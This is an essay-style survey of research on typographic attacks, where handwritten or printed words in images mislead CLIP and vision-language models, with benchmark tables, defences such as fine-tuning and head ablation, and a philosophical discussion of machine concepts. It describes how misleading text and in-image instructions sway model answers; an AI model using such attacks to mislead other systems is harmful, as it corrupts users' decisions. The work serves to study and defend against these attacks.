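The evidence from sound symbolism is much weaker than the evidence from typographic attacks. Handwritten notes mislead a wide range of encoders, and the effect is easy to reproduce with pen and paper. Studies of sound symbolism disagree about whether CLIP shows it, and the positive result is a modest tendency among typed words. These studies also don't test whether CLIP distinguishes a thing from its written name, which the apple labelled "iPod" gives reason to doubt.

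A more informative experiment would use sounds that people match with one kind of shape but that appear in their language's words for another. Japanese words with "p" may provide some examples. If Japanese listeners match invented words full of "p" with spiky shapes, a model trained on Japanese captions that matched them with round shapes would be following the vocabulary rather than the human sense of sound.

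## Newer vision-language models: do they still fail this way?

Shah defended CLIP for mistaking an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod by pointing out that it had no way to answer "an apple with a note on it". Vision-language models can give that answer because they respond in text. Anyone can show one of them the apple, ask what the object is, and then ask what the note says. If these models still call the apple an iPod, the lack of a suitable caption isn't the reason. If they no longer do, either their concepts have improved or something later in the network corrects the mistake.

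### Hundreds of vectors instead of one embedding

In most vision-language models, a small adapter converts the image encoder's vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. CLIP compares captions with a single embedding of the whole picture, but Liu and colleagues point out that many vision-language models instead use a separate vector for each patch of the picture. LLaVA 1.5's image encoder, for example, cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.

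Write $v_1, \dots, v_n$ for these vectors, $g$ for the adapter and $q$ for the typed question. The language model chooses each word $w_{k+1}$ of its answer from the probabilities

$$
P\big(w_{k+1} \mid g(v_1), \dots, g(v_n),\; q,\; w_1, \dots, w_k\big)
$$

Vectors from different parts of the image stay partly separate in these models, so those for the note can represent "iPod" while those for the fruit represent "apple". The separation is incomplete because the encoder's attention heads have already moved information between patches. CLIP computes an image's embedding without using the caption, whereas a language model can use the fruit's patches to answer one question and the note's patches to answer another. It also answers in free text, so it can say that the note is a label.

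### Three failures under one name

Researchers use "typographic attack" for several failures that tell us different things about a model's concepts.

In the apple example, the model misnames the object, calling it by the written word. This kind of failure is the most directly relevant to the question of concepts, because the model has at some point treated the word as evidence that the thing is there.

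A model can also name every object correctly and still let writing sway an answer that should depend on the scene. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, illustrate this with a driving scene in which misleading text makes a model answer that a car must stop when it may proceed. Such errors are less clear evidence about a model's concepts than misnamed objects are. A model that calls a white cloth blue because someone wrote "blue" beside it may have confused the word with the colour, or it may just be relying on what people write, as we do when we read the label on a bottle.

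Finally, a model may treat writing in a picture as an instruction and carry it out. This is a security problem about whose instructions the model should follow, and it shows little about the model's concepts.

### The first tests, in 2024

Two papers from 2024 showed that models that answer in text have the same weakness as CLIP. Cheng and colleagues built a set of pictures with misleading text for several kinds of task. They found that the text's size, colour and opacity all affected how well it misled the models.

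In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), Qraitem and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and three open models, LLaVA 1.5, MiniGPT4-2 and InstructBLIP. Earlier attacks had pasted the name of a random class at a random place on the picture. Qraitem and colleagues instead had a vision-language model write the misleading text, which significantly lowered even GPT-4V's accuracy at classifying pictures. A model could therefore generate text to mislead models like itself and still be misled by such text. All four models are now several generations old, so these results don't show how current models behave.

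### Twelve models and the sticky notes

The best figures for misnaming come from SCAM, the collection of photographs of objects beside handwritten notes. In the journal version of March 2026, Westerhoff and colleagues tested twelve vision-language models and the 99 CLIP-type encoders on the photographs. They asked "What entity is depicted in the image?" and offered two answers, the object and the written word, in random order. The newest of the twelve was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025.

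| Model | Writing painted over | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
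| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The "B" figures give each model's size in billions of parameters. Averaged over the twelve models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 72.0%, a drop of about 27 percentage points, almost exactly the average for the encoders. Results varied widely between models. LLaVA-Llama 3 chose the written word on about 700 of the 1,162 photographs, while GPT-4o, which did better than any of the 99 encoders, chose it on about 37.

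Nearly all the handwritten notes that fooled the encoders also worked in print, but the overlap was smaller for the vision-language models. Handwritten notes fooled the average model on 325 photographs and printed notes on 297, but only 201 photographs were in both groups, so about 62% of the successful handwritten notes also worked in print. For these models, printed text can therefore stand in for handwriting on average but not for particular pictures.

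Shah's objection applies here too, because the test tells the model to answer with only the letter. A model that could have described a clock with a note beside it had no chance to do so. As with CLIP, this doesn't excuse the wrong answers, but it means the test doesn't measure these models' ability to describe a label, which sets them apart from CLIP.

### Encoder or language model?

Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the smaller models do badly because their image encoders are weak, especially the OpenAI encoder in every LLaVA model they tested. That encoder scored only 33.9% on the handwritten notes when tested on its own. But they identify it only in the LLaVA models, so this encoder doesn't explain why the two smaller Gemma models do as badly.

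The three LLaVA 1.6 models use the same encoder, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions scored 58% and the 34-billion version scored 85%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained enough information to name most of the objects that the encoder gets wrong when used as a classifier. The largest model is also the best of the three at reading text. On TextVQA, a test of questions about writing in photographs, it scored 69.3% and the 13-billion version scored 66.9%. So its resistance to the notes doesn't come from failing to read them.

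Size explains only part of the difference between models. Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. The three LLaVA models also contain different language models, trained on different data. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to the size and quality of the language model, and quality may account for much of it.

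Westerhoff and colleagues then tested the encoder's role directly by building two versions of LLaVA 1.5 that differed only in their image encoder. One used the usual OpenAI encoder, and the other used CLIPA, an encoder of similar design that had scored 74.8% on the handwritten notes when tested alone. If the encoder determined the outcome, the second version should have been far more robust.

| | OpenAI's encoder | CLIPA encoder |
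|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone, handwritten word | 33.9% | 74.8% |
| LLaVA 1.5, writing painted over | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5, handwritten word | 54.7% | 45.5% |

The new copy was worse on both kinds of picture, and handwriting lowered its score by 44 percentage points, compared with 42 for the original. The advantage of about 41 points disappeared. A likely reason is that an encoder's score on its own depends on how much weight its summary of the picture gives to writing. LLaVA's language model works from the patches instead of that summary. The patches contain the word in both encoders, and the language model has to learn its own weighting. The experiment used one small language model and no tuning, and the CLIPA copy was generally weaker, so a better encoder might still help if researchers integrated it more carefully.

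### Reading and ignoring in the same picture

A model that couldn't read would do very well on SCAM but would be useless for many purposes. Waseda and colleagues therefore built RIO-Bench, which tests whether the same model can read the text in a picture for one question and ignore it for another.

They started from the TextVQA photographs, which already had questions about the text in them, and used existing object labels to add questions about objects. One photograph shows traffic signs with numbers on them. The object question asks which of these is present: a traffic sign, a fire hydrant, a house or a boy. The attack prints "fire hydrant" in an empty part of the picture. The reading question asks for the numbers on the signs, 617 and 619, and the attack prints "300" some distance from them. Each question also has a clean version without the added text.

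The added word in the object questions is always one of the wrong options. Waseda and colleagues chose these options from a hierarchy of classes, so that one is closely related to the right answer and others are more distantly related. Six open models answered 92–97% of the object questions correctly on clean pictures and 51–74% with the added word.

Words closely related to the pictured object lowered accuracy more. Qwen2.5-VL was right 71.5% of the time when the word was distantly related and 58.0% when it was closely related. Related words also slow people down more when they name a drawing. But a closely related option is the hardest to rule out even when the image has no writing, and the clean score doesn't separate the options by how closely they are related to the object. So some of this effect may come from ordinary confusion between similar objects.

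In another version, the models had to list the objects themselves. Waseda and colleagues scored the answers by

$$
\text{score} = M(\text{true object}) - M(\text{written word})
$$

where $M$ measures how often the answer matches a class name, counting a match if the name is among the five closest. A model that lists both the traffic sign and the fire hydrant therefore gains nothing. The score for Qwen2.5-VL fell from 59.6 to 26.0 and the score for Llama 3.2 Vision from 57.6 to 13.0. These are much larger losses than on the multiple-choice questions, so fixed options don't seem to be what makes the models fail. However, the question told the models to answer only with object names, which again ruled out "a sign with the words 'fire hydrant' on it".

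### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Telling models to ignore the writing did not help in two studies. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to their question, and the models were about as easy to mislead as before. A small model may not know what a typographic attack is, but the wording probably isn't the whole problem, because Qwen2-VL got worse at naming ink colours when Teker and colleagues told it plainly to ignore the written word.

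*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the instruction to the image encoder itself. The resulting embedding can represent either the object or the writing in a picture, depending on the instruction, and telling the encoder to ignore text makes it more robust to a sticker with the wrong class name. This removes a basic limit of CLIP, which can't be told which part of a picture matters. But the encoder may have learned only to produce two kinds of embedding on request, without gaining a better concept of a name.

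Waseda and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning, using a prompt from Cheng and colleagues that directs the model to the visual content before it answers. They also fine-tuned each model separately on two sets of 16,000 examples. One set contained only object questions with misleading words, which rewards a model for ignoring text. The other was half object questions and half reading questions, so the model had to learn when to use text. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on the multiple-choice object questions with a misleading word, followed by accuracy on the ordinary reading questions.

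| Model | Unchanged | Step-by-step prompt | Trained to ignore text | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 73.7 / 49.5 | 71.4 / 46.1 | 98.1 / 30.3 | 97.9 / 53.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 68.3 / 54.5 | 78.7 / 50.5 | 97.6 / 15.3 | 97.0 / 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 65.9 / 84.6 | 76.1 / 71.4 | 99.0 / 80.9 | 98.5 / 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 72.4 / 84.0 | 64.0 / 72.1 | 98.7 / 68.5 | 98.7 / 84.1 |
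| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11B | 59.2 / 65.5 | 73.8 / 70.0 | 98.8 / 58.5 | 98.6 / 81.3 |
| SmolVLM, 2B | 51.3 / 72.3 | 57.6 / 71.1 | 94.9 / 35.4 | 93.3 / 68.9 |

The step-by-step prompt helped four models on the attacked object questions and hurt two, including Qwen3-VL, the newest in the test. It helped all six when they had to list the objects themselves, though Qwen3-VL improved only from 29.4 to 31.8. Reading got worse in five of the six models, by 12 or 13 percentage points for the two Qwen models. Waseda and colleagues think this is because the prompt steers the model towards objects whatever the question. If so, the prompt makes a model attend less to writing in general without teaching it when writing matters.

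This is a weak test of reasoning because the six models are small, and a fixed prompt that asks for a few steps is very different from training a model to reason at length before it answers. Patel and colleagues did test models that can reason this way, but on long lists of colour words, so we can't infer from their result how such models would handle a note on an apple.

### What the training taught the models

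Fine-tuning worked far better than any prompt. All six models scored at least 93% on questions about objects in attacked images, and after the mixed training they read text about as well as before, or better. Waseda and colleagues conclude that the models learned a new ability to decide from context when to read text and when to ignore it.

Their own figures suggest that the models also learned something simpler. A model that ignored the added word would do equally well with and without it, but after the ignore-text training, all six models did slightly better with the misleading word than on clean pictures. Qwen2.5-VL scored 98.4% on clean pictures and 99.7% when the word was a close relative of the right answer, the most harmful kind before training. The likeliest explanation is that the models learned to treat the added word as a sign of a wrong answer, which it always was in training.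 Ruling out the closest wrong answer then makes the question easier. The differences are mostly under one percentage point, but four of the six models also did better with the misleading word after the mixed training. The two Qwen models also did about one point better on reading questions when the picture contained a misleading phrase.

A model that follows this rule would go wrong when a label is correct, as most labels are. Printing the right object's name on each picture would test for this, but Waseda and colleagues don't report such a test. Correct labels raised CLIP's accuracy in Fort's experiment, but they might lower the accuracy of these fine-tuned models. The same process also added printed words in random fonts to both the training and test pictures, so the models may have learned to spot pasted text, as a classifier did in *Dyslexify*. It is unknown whether the gains would carry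 over to SCAM's handwritten notes.

Even if the models learned a shortcut, it matters where in the network they learned it. Waseda and colleagues repeated the mixed training on two models, updating only the image encoder or only the language model.

| Part trained | LLaVA 1.5, attacked objects | LLaVA 1.5, reading | Qwen2.5-VL, attacked objects | Qwen2.5-VL, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 49.5% | 65.9% | 84.6% |
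| Image encoder only | 83.8% | 41.7% | 62.3% | 84.6% |
| Language model only | 97.8% | 50.5% | 98.5% | 83.2% |
| Both | 97.9% | 53.3% | 98.5% | 84.3% |

Training only the language model worked almost as well as training both parts. The encoder still produced the same vectors, so they must already have contained what the model needed to answer correctly. The results of training only the encoder are harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5-VL, three of the four scores Waseda and colleagues report changed by less than a tenth of a point, which may mean that the training barely altered the encoder.

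They also looked at LLaVA's attention in an example with a computer monitor and the words "Remote Control". In the last layer, the original model attended strongly to the words. The fine-tuned models attended to the words in an earlier layer and to the monitor later. This would fit a model that reads the words and then stops using them, but it is a single picture, and attention maps are a rough guide to what a network uses.

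### Switching off the reading heads

If the language model determines whether a misleading word changes the answer, repairing the image encoder should help little. Liu and colleagues tested this by applying their defence to the image encoders of seven vision-language models. It raised accuracy on RIO-Bench's object questions with a misleading word by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points, whereas the same approach had raised CLIP-type classifiers' accuracy on typographic attacks by 8 to 36 points.

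| Model | Unchanged | Reading heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 48.2% | 49.8% |
| InternVL3.5, 14B | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | 65.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 70.1% | 71.7% |

The abstract calls these gains "substantial", but they look small. The paper explains that its best method, which cuts off what CLIP's heads pass to the class token, can't apply here because many vision-language models have no class token. Liu and colleagues instead replaced the heads' whole output with zeros. They ranked the heads by their effect on the first patch, in the top left corner, assuming that it has taken over the class token's role. If that assumption is wrong, they may have switched off the wrong heads. A simpler reason for the small gains is that heads move information between patches,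 so switching one off doesn't remove the letters from the patches that cover them, and the language model can still read the word there.

The unchanged scores also matter because these models date from 2025, much later than the ones in the first tests. Two of the seven chose a wrong answer more than half the time. Larger versions weren't reliably better. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did worse than the 8-billion one, and the larger InternVL did worse than the smaller one.

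### Which words sway an answer

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (August 2026) studied which properties of the text in a picture distract these models. They took 600 attacked pictures with questions and edited only the added text, in ten ways. Five edits changed how the text looked, for example by blurring or rotating it. The other five changed or removed what it said, for example by replacing "pen" with "object", putting in meaningless characters or deleting the word.

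Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, answered 88.9% of the questions correctly on clean pictures and 57.1% with the misleading text. Changing the text's appearance raised accuracy to 64.6%, recovering about 24% of the loss, while changing its content raised accuracy to 86.6%, recovering about 93%. Deleting a word removes its appearance along with its meaning, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two, but it does show that the models respond to the word and not just to the presence of lettering.

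In a second experiment, on 1,810 pictures, Lu and colleagues varied whether the added text was relevant to the question and whether it matched the picture. Relevant text that didn't match the picture lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points more than relevant text that did. When the text was irrelevant, accuracy was close to that on clean pictures, and whether the text matched the picture made little difference.

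This finding narrows down when the failure happens but doesn't show why. The models may be confusing words with things, or they may only be relying on writing when it seems to offer an answer. Both explanations predict the same result, because even if a model treated the word "taxi" as a taxi, the taxi would be irrelevant to a question about the colour of a cloth. The word would cause errors only when someone asked what was in the picture.

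The defence that Lu and colleagues built on this result works entirely from outside the model. QuISE asks the model which text in the picture might affect its answer, replaces that text with two different irrelevant words, and puts the question again for each edited picture. If $y_0$ is the answer to the original picture and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers to the edited ones, the final answer is

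$$
\hat{y} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } y_1 \text{ and } y_2 \text{ are valid and agree} \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The second line preserves correct answers to questions that depend on reading. If someone asks for the speed limit on a sign and QuISE replaces the number with "violin" and then with "carpet", the two answers will probably differ or make no sense, so QuISE keeps the original answer. Across four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, QuISE corrected 68–75% of the answers that the misleading text had turned from right to wrong. It introduced errors in only 0.5–1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the text.

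QuISE doesn't change the model's concepts, so its success shows how much a check after perception can achieve. The check depends on the model's own ability to identify text that might matter. So a model can often identify the misleading word when prompted to, but still give that word as its answer without that prompt.

### The newest models

İncidelen and colleagues tested the newest models in this work, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, but their benchmark, DecoyBench, has models read two overlaid texts and includes no objects with misleading labels. The newest models tested on misleading labels, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1-mini, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, all date from 2025.

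Researchers have moved on to other tasks in 2026. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) concerns models that judge whether a picture is AI-generated, and *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) extends the attacks to reasoning about sound and pictures together. Detecting AI-generated pictures doesn't require naming an object, so the first paper is more about swaying a model's answer than making it misname something.

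A short search turned up no test of whether written words make the current leading models misname objects. The problem may be solved, since the 2024 version of GPT-4o was already right on about 97% of SCAM's pictures with notes, but the current models may still fail on harder pictures.

### Better concepts or better checking?

Among the models tested, misnaming has become much rarer in the best ones but persists in smaller open ones. CLIP's answer depends on a fixed mixture of the evidence for the word and the evidence for the object. But a newer vision-language model can be right or wrong about the same picture depending on how the question is worded, whether it has been trained on a few thousand extra examples, or whether it first has to find the misleading text.

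Most of the evidence suggests that the improvement happens after the image encoder. A larger language model helped LLaVA even with the same encoder, while a more robust encoder didn't help. Training the language model was enough to produce the improvement, and switching off the encoder's reading heads made almost no difference. So the progress since 2021 is weak evidence about whether CLIP's own concepts were humanlike, because a vision-language model can answer correctly even if its encoder is as easy to mislead as before.

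That doesn't settle whether the whole model has a better concept of a name. The conflict test by Wang and colleagues gives some evidence, because the models answered questions about the writing and about the object on the same pictures. Even if they never got both questions wrong about the same picture, their accuracy on the writing and on the object means that they got both right for at least

$$
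82.0\% + 72.1\% - 100\% = 54.1\%
$$

of the pictures on average. Some of these will be lucky guesses. Still, for about half the pictures or more, the models gave the word when someone asked for the word and the object when someone asked for the object. CLIP mostly failed at the equivalent task with coloured words. This is the best sign so far that a network can use the difference between a thing and its written name and doesn't merely contain it.

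People who read the note and still answer "apple" do so because they know what the question is about. A language model does something similar when it learns which patches to consult for which question. If this counts as having the right concepts in people, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count in a model that does it reliably, even though one could call it control rather than understanding. But most of these models don't do it reliably. Qwen3-VL reads well, yet it answered more than a quarter of RIO-Bench's object questions wrong when a misleading word was present, and prompting it to think step by step made it worse.

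## Arguments from the findings to a claim about concepts

A model that answers "apple" may have the right concept or only good control over its answers. Which of these is true depends on what having a concept involves, and most discussions of CLIP leave that open. Their reasoning fits two short arguments, and the experimental findings in both are fairly secure.

The argument for humanlike abstraction goes:

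1. Some neurons in the human brain respond alike to a photograph of a thing, a drawing of it and its written name.
2. A system that responds alike to all three has an abstract concept of the thing.
3. Some units in CLIP respond alike to all three.
4. So CLIP abstracts as people do.

The argument for foreign concepts goes:

1. Anyone who has the concept of an apple knows that a label does not change the fruit.
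2. CLIP classifies an apple labelled "iPod" as an iPod.
3. A system that knew what labels do would not make this mistake.
4. So CLIP's concept of an apple is not ours.

Both arguments are doubtful where they move from the findings to a claim about concepts. The argument that CLIP's concepts are humanlike depends on the invariance criterion, and the argument that they are foreign infers from a mistake that CLIP lacks some knowledge. Both conclusions could be true at once. If "abstracts as people do" means only that CLIP connects a thing with its name, CLIP could do this and still treat the name as one more example of the thing.

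### From similar responses to similar concepts

The patients could talk about Halle Berry and could tell her apart from her name, so it was clear without the recordings that they had a concept of her. The recordings showed how the brain handles that concept. In CLIP, the units are a large part of the evidence that there is a concept at all, so the same pattern of responses has to support a much bigger claim.

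*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises claims about Centaur, a language model that predicts human behaviour. It describes a related mistake, the "ascription fallacy", which is to conclude that a model's results or internal representations come from the same cognitive process as ours because they match ours under some analysis. The humanlike argument makes this mistake if "as people do" refers to the process.

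People are also quick to see minds in simple mechanisms. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) cites Braitenberg vehicles, which follow simple rules but look as if they feel fear, aggression or love. People may similarly read a humanlike concept into a unit that fires at Spider-Man's mask and at the word "spider". The contributions listed with *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* credit Nick Cammarata with drawing the connection to the brain, which became the framing of the whole article. That framing probably affected which units the researchers put first, but it doesn't make the comparison wrong.

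The opposite mistake is to dismiss a machine's ability because it works differently from ours. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that a network that learned a general method of addition no person uses would still be able to add, whereas a giant table of memorised sums would not, because it couldn't handle new ones. CLIP's units respond to new pictures, so they aren't such a table. The humanlike argument is therefore more plausible if its conclusion is only that CLIP groups many things as people do, by whatever means.

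### Is the invariance criterion any good?

The criterion can't be a definition of having a concept, because a four-year-old who can't read knows what an apple is, and so does someone blind from birth. Most adults also have a concept of debt, which nobody can photograph.

One could repair the criterion by requiring a system to respond alike to every form in which it can take in a thing. The four-year-old would then have to respond alike to sights and the spoken name. The test would stay the same for CLIP, which can take in photographs, drawings and writing in the Latin alphabet. Even then, the criterion is too strict for single units. Most human neurons that respond to a picture don't respond to the name, and CLIP recognises San Francisco even though OpenAI could find no unit for it.

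The criterion is also too broad. Goh and colleagues mention a unit for mornings that also responds to pictures of breakfast, and a unit for angels that also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. Units like these could respond to photographs, drawings and names while tracking a topic or a coincidence of spelling rather than a kind of thing.

Requiring a unit to respond to nothing but the concept would exclude CLIP's topic units, but it would probably also exclude many of the human concept cells that inspired the criterion. The "Aniston" neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow, and another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

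Applying the criterion to the apple raises a worse problem. A photograph and a drawing show a thing, while a written name only refers to it. A person with the concept knows this difference, but the criterion requires the same response to all three. A network that couldn't tell an iPod from the word "iPod" at all would therefore meet it perfectly. The same behaviour is evidence of abstraction in the humanlike argument and of confusion in the foreign one.

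Millière and Rathkopf suggest treating human abilities as templates for starting a search, not as conditions that every mind has to meet. They borrow the term "investigative kinds" for this from the philosopher Ali Boyle. The invariance criterion works well as a template because it helped OpenAI's researchers find units that deserved a closer look. But it can't show whether the network as a whole distinguishes a name from the thing it names.

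### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Apples grow on trees" uses the word "apples" to talk about fruit, while "'Apples' has six letters" mentions the word itself. Within three days of the paper's publication in March 2021, a commentator on social media blamed CLIP's mistake partly on this distinction and credited Gwern Branwen with raising it.

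The distinction between using and mentioning a word applies to language, and a photograph of an apple does neither. The distinction enters CLIP's task through the captions. "A photo of an iPod" uses the word "iPod", while "an apple with a note that says 'iPod'" mentions it. When the list of captions contains only names of objects, every caption uses its words, so CLIP can't give an answer that mentions one.

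Labels complicate this because a label normally uses its word to say what something is. People who see "sugar" on a jar are usually right to believe that it contains sugar. Someone who sees "iPod" on an apple has to know both that the word is not the device and that this label is false. CLIP's mistake could come from a failure at either point. If the photograph showed a closed box with "iPod" on it, most people would also answer "iPod", and they would be trusting the label without confusing words with things. The apple case is odd because the fruit is in plain view.

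When CLIP can only choose from a list of object names, we can't tell whether the attack shows that it lacks the distinction between use and mention or only that its answers can't express it. Branwen told Shah that CLIP does know the difference, and thought it deserved credit for noticing that the word and the thing are related. But his evidence was that better captions succeed, and an encoder that merely adds up "apple" and "iPod" would also score those captions higher.

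Written words also misled the linear probes, which have no captions and so no words to use or mention. Some of the error therefore probably arises before any caption is involved.

### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics to image classifiers. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Psychologists use the distinction when they study infants, who drop their toys as if they expected them to float. Because infants have poor control of their hands, researchers instead show them objects that seem to hang in the air. The infants stare longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they already know unsupported objects fall.

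The distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps only because of their vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the language's grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability.

Firestone's article appeared three months before OpenAI announced CLIP, but it contains an argument much like Shah's defence. Image classifiers had confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Zhou and Firestone showed the patterns to people and made them choose from the classifiers' own labels, so they, like the classifiers, could not answer "stripes on a swirling background". People agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.

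This excuse is weaker for the apple, because "Granny Smith" is on the list and fits it, while no label on the list fitted the noise. A person choosing from CLIP's list would presumably pick "Granny Smith". Still, the experiment would be easy to run, and people who saw the picture only very briefly might do worse than we expect.

Firestone also recommends looking at more than the top answer. If one person calls Michelangelo's *David* "man" and another calls it "marble", we don't conclude that they see differently, since each might have given the other's answer next. In one of Goh and colleagues' examples, a picture of a meerkat has the word "iPod" written across it eight times. The network gives 95.5% to iPod, followed by weasel, remote control and hamster, and then meerkat at 0.2%. Many benchmarks would count this as correct because they accept any answer in the top five. The network also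 ranked two other small animals in the top five, so the meerkat evidently still affected the ranking.

Other differences between people and machines come from the eye. Fort could change CLIP's answer with pixel changes that people barely notice, and we might miss them only because our eyes are less precise than a digital file. Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, who designed such changes to fool networks that viewed pictures through a model of the human retina. People who briefly saw the resulting pictures of cats also took them for dogs. The eye can't explain why people and CLIP differ on the apple, since people can read the note.

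Training might explain CLIP's reliance on writing, however. Many image classifiers rely on texture and classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, but networks trained on pictures in which texture was useless learned to rely on shape. CLIP's reliance on writing likewise depends on how often captions repeat the words in their pictures. But retraining produces a different network, so its success doesn't show that the original had the same ability. Firestone's own example of real ignorance is an English speaker who can't understand Mandarin, and this person doesn't already know the language just because lessons would help.

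#### What the reading heads interfere with

*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) lists a growing body of work in the spirit of Firestone's, much of it on language models. Millière and Rathkopf's contribution is the most useful for CLIP. They think researchers usually apply the distinction between performance and competence in one direction only, warning that a good score may not reflect competence but forgetting that a bad score may hide it. They also define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, rather than as "knowledge", which might seem to beg the question about machines.

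One hidden obstacle they describe is interference inside the network. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A network could learn a general method and still get new sums wrong because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its score improved once training had removed them. The heads that *Dyslexify* switches off look similar. CLIP can recognise the apple, but the reading heads interfere, and accuracy recovers when they are switched off.

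Whether this excuses CLIP depends on which ability is being tested. Millière and Rathkopf count interference as external only if the interfering process is conceptually distinct from that ability. Reading is distinct from recognising apples, so typographic errors don't show that CLIP can't recognise apples. But the argument that CLIP's concepts are foreign is about knowing what labels do, and giving a written word too much weight is a failure of that ability. The defence therefore works against the claim that CLIP has no concept of an apple, but does little against the claim that CLIP doesn't treat names as names.

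#### How much the foreign argument asks of people

The first premise of the foreign argument may also set too high a standard for humans. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. A two-year-old can have a concept of an apple without any beliefs about what written labels do. A safer premise would be that people with the concept don't let a label outweigh the fruit in front of them.

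The two-year-old meets this weaker standard only because she can't read, and an older image classifier that never learned to read meets it for the same reason. Goh and colleagues point out that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. It would be strange to credit the older classifier with a more humanlike concept of an apple than CLIP's because it can't read, so resisting the note is not enough to show that a system has our concept.

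Appeals to competence could be used to excuse every failure. Firestone guards against this with a case where no excuse is left. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge simple drawings. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. People find this task trivial, and they had the same two answers to choose from as the networks. Anyone who defends CLIP should likewise name the obstacle they blame for a mistake, remove it and see whether the mistake goes away.

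### What people have concluded from the apple

OpenAI's position doesn't fully fit either argument. Under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction", OpenAI wrote that the top layers of many deep networks are "completely dominated" by high-level abstractions and that CLIP differs only in degree. Its researchers thought CLIP may "over-abstract", simplifying common patterns so much that it overgeneralises. Some of their examples are ugly, such as a unit for immigration that responds to Latin America. On this view, abstraction causes both CLIP's likeness to people and its mistakes.

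This is a good description of the units, but it treats abstraction as something a network can have more or less of. The question about the apple is which differences the network ignores. Writers on natural abstraction offer a more precise way to put this. They define an abstraction of a thing $X$ as a summary $f(X)$ that keeps whatever affects things elsewhere. For some other thing $Y$, the summary is good enough if

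$$
P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))
$$

that is, if knowing all the details of $X$ wouldn't improve a prediction of $Y$. Let $X$ be the scene with the apple. If $Y$ is a caption, a summary that mixes iPods with the word "iPod" may lose very little. If $Y$ is what happens when someone takes a bite, the same summary is useless. A natural abstraction should be useful for predicting almost anything else, so CLIP's topic units are poor examples of one even when they look human.

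Some alignment writers have been more impressed by these units. One who shared the paper in 2021 felt that the units brought networks uncomfortably close to understanding abstract concepts, and so to artificial general intelligence. This reaction conflates two questions that Firestone separates, whether a machine's processing resembles ours and whether the machine really has a mind. The units are mostly evidence about the first question.

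A later survey of the evidence for natural abstraction concludes that CLIP supports at least a weak form of the hypothesis, since its units group things much as people do. The survey treats units with several unrelated meanings, and classifiers that rely on texture, as possible evidence against the hypothesis. It explains much of this with Chris Olah's idea that networks pass through a stage of confused concepts before they become strong enough to form human ones. If the labelled apple belongs to this stage, stronger models should stop making the mistake. The evidence on this is mixed. Larger CLIP-type encoders resist written labels no better than small ones, but the best vision-language models resist them well.

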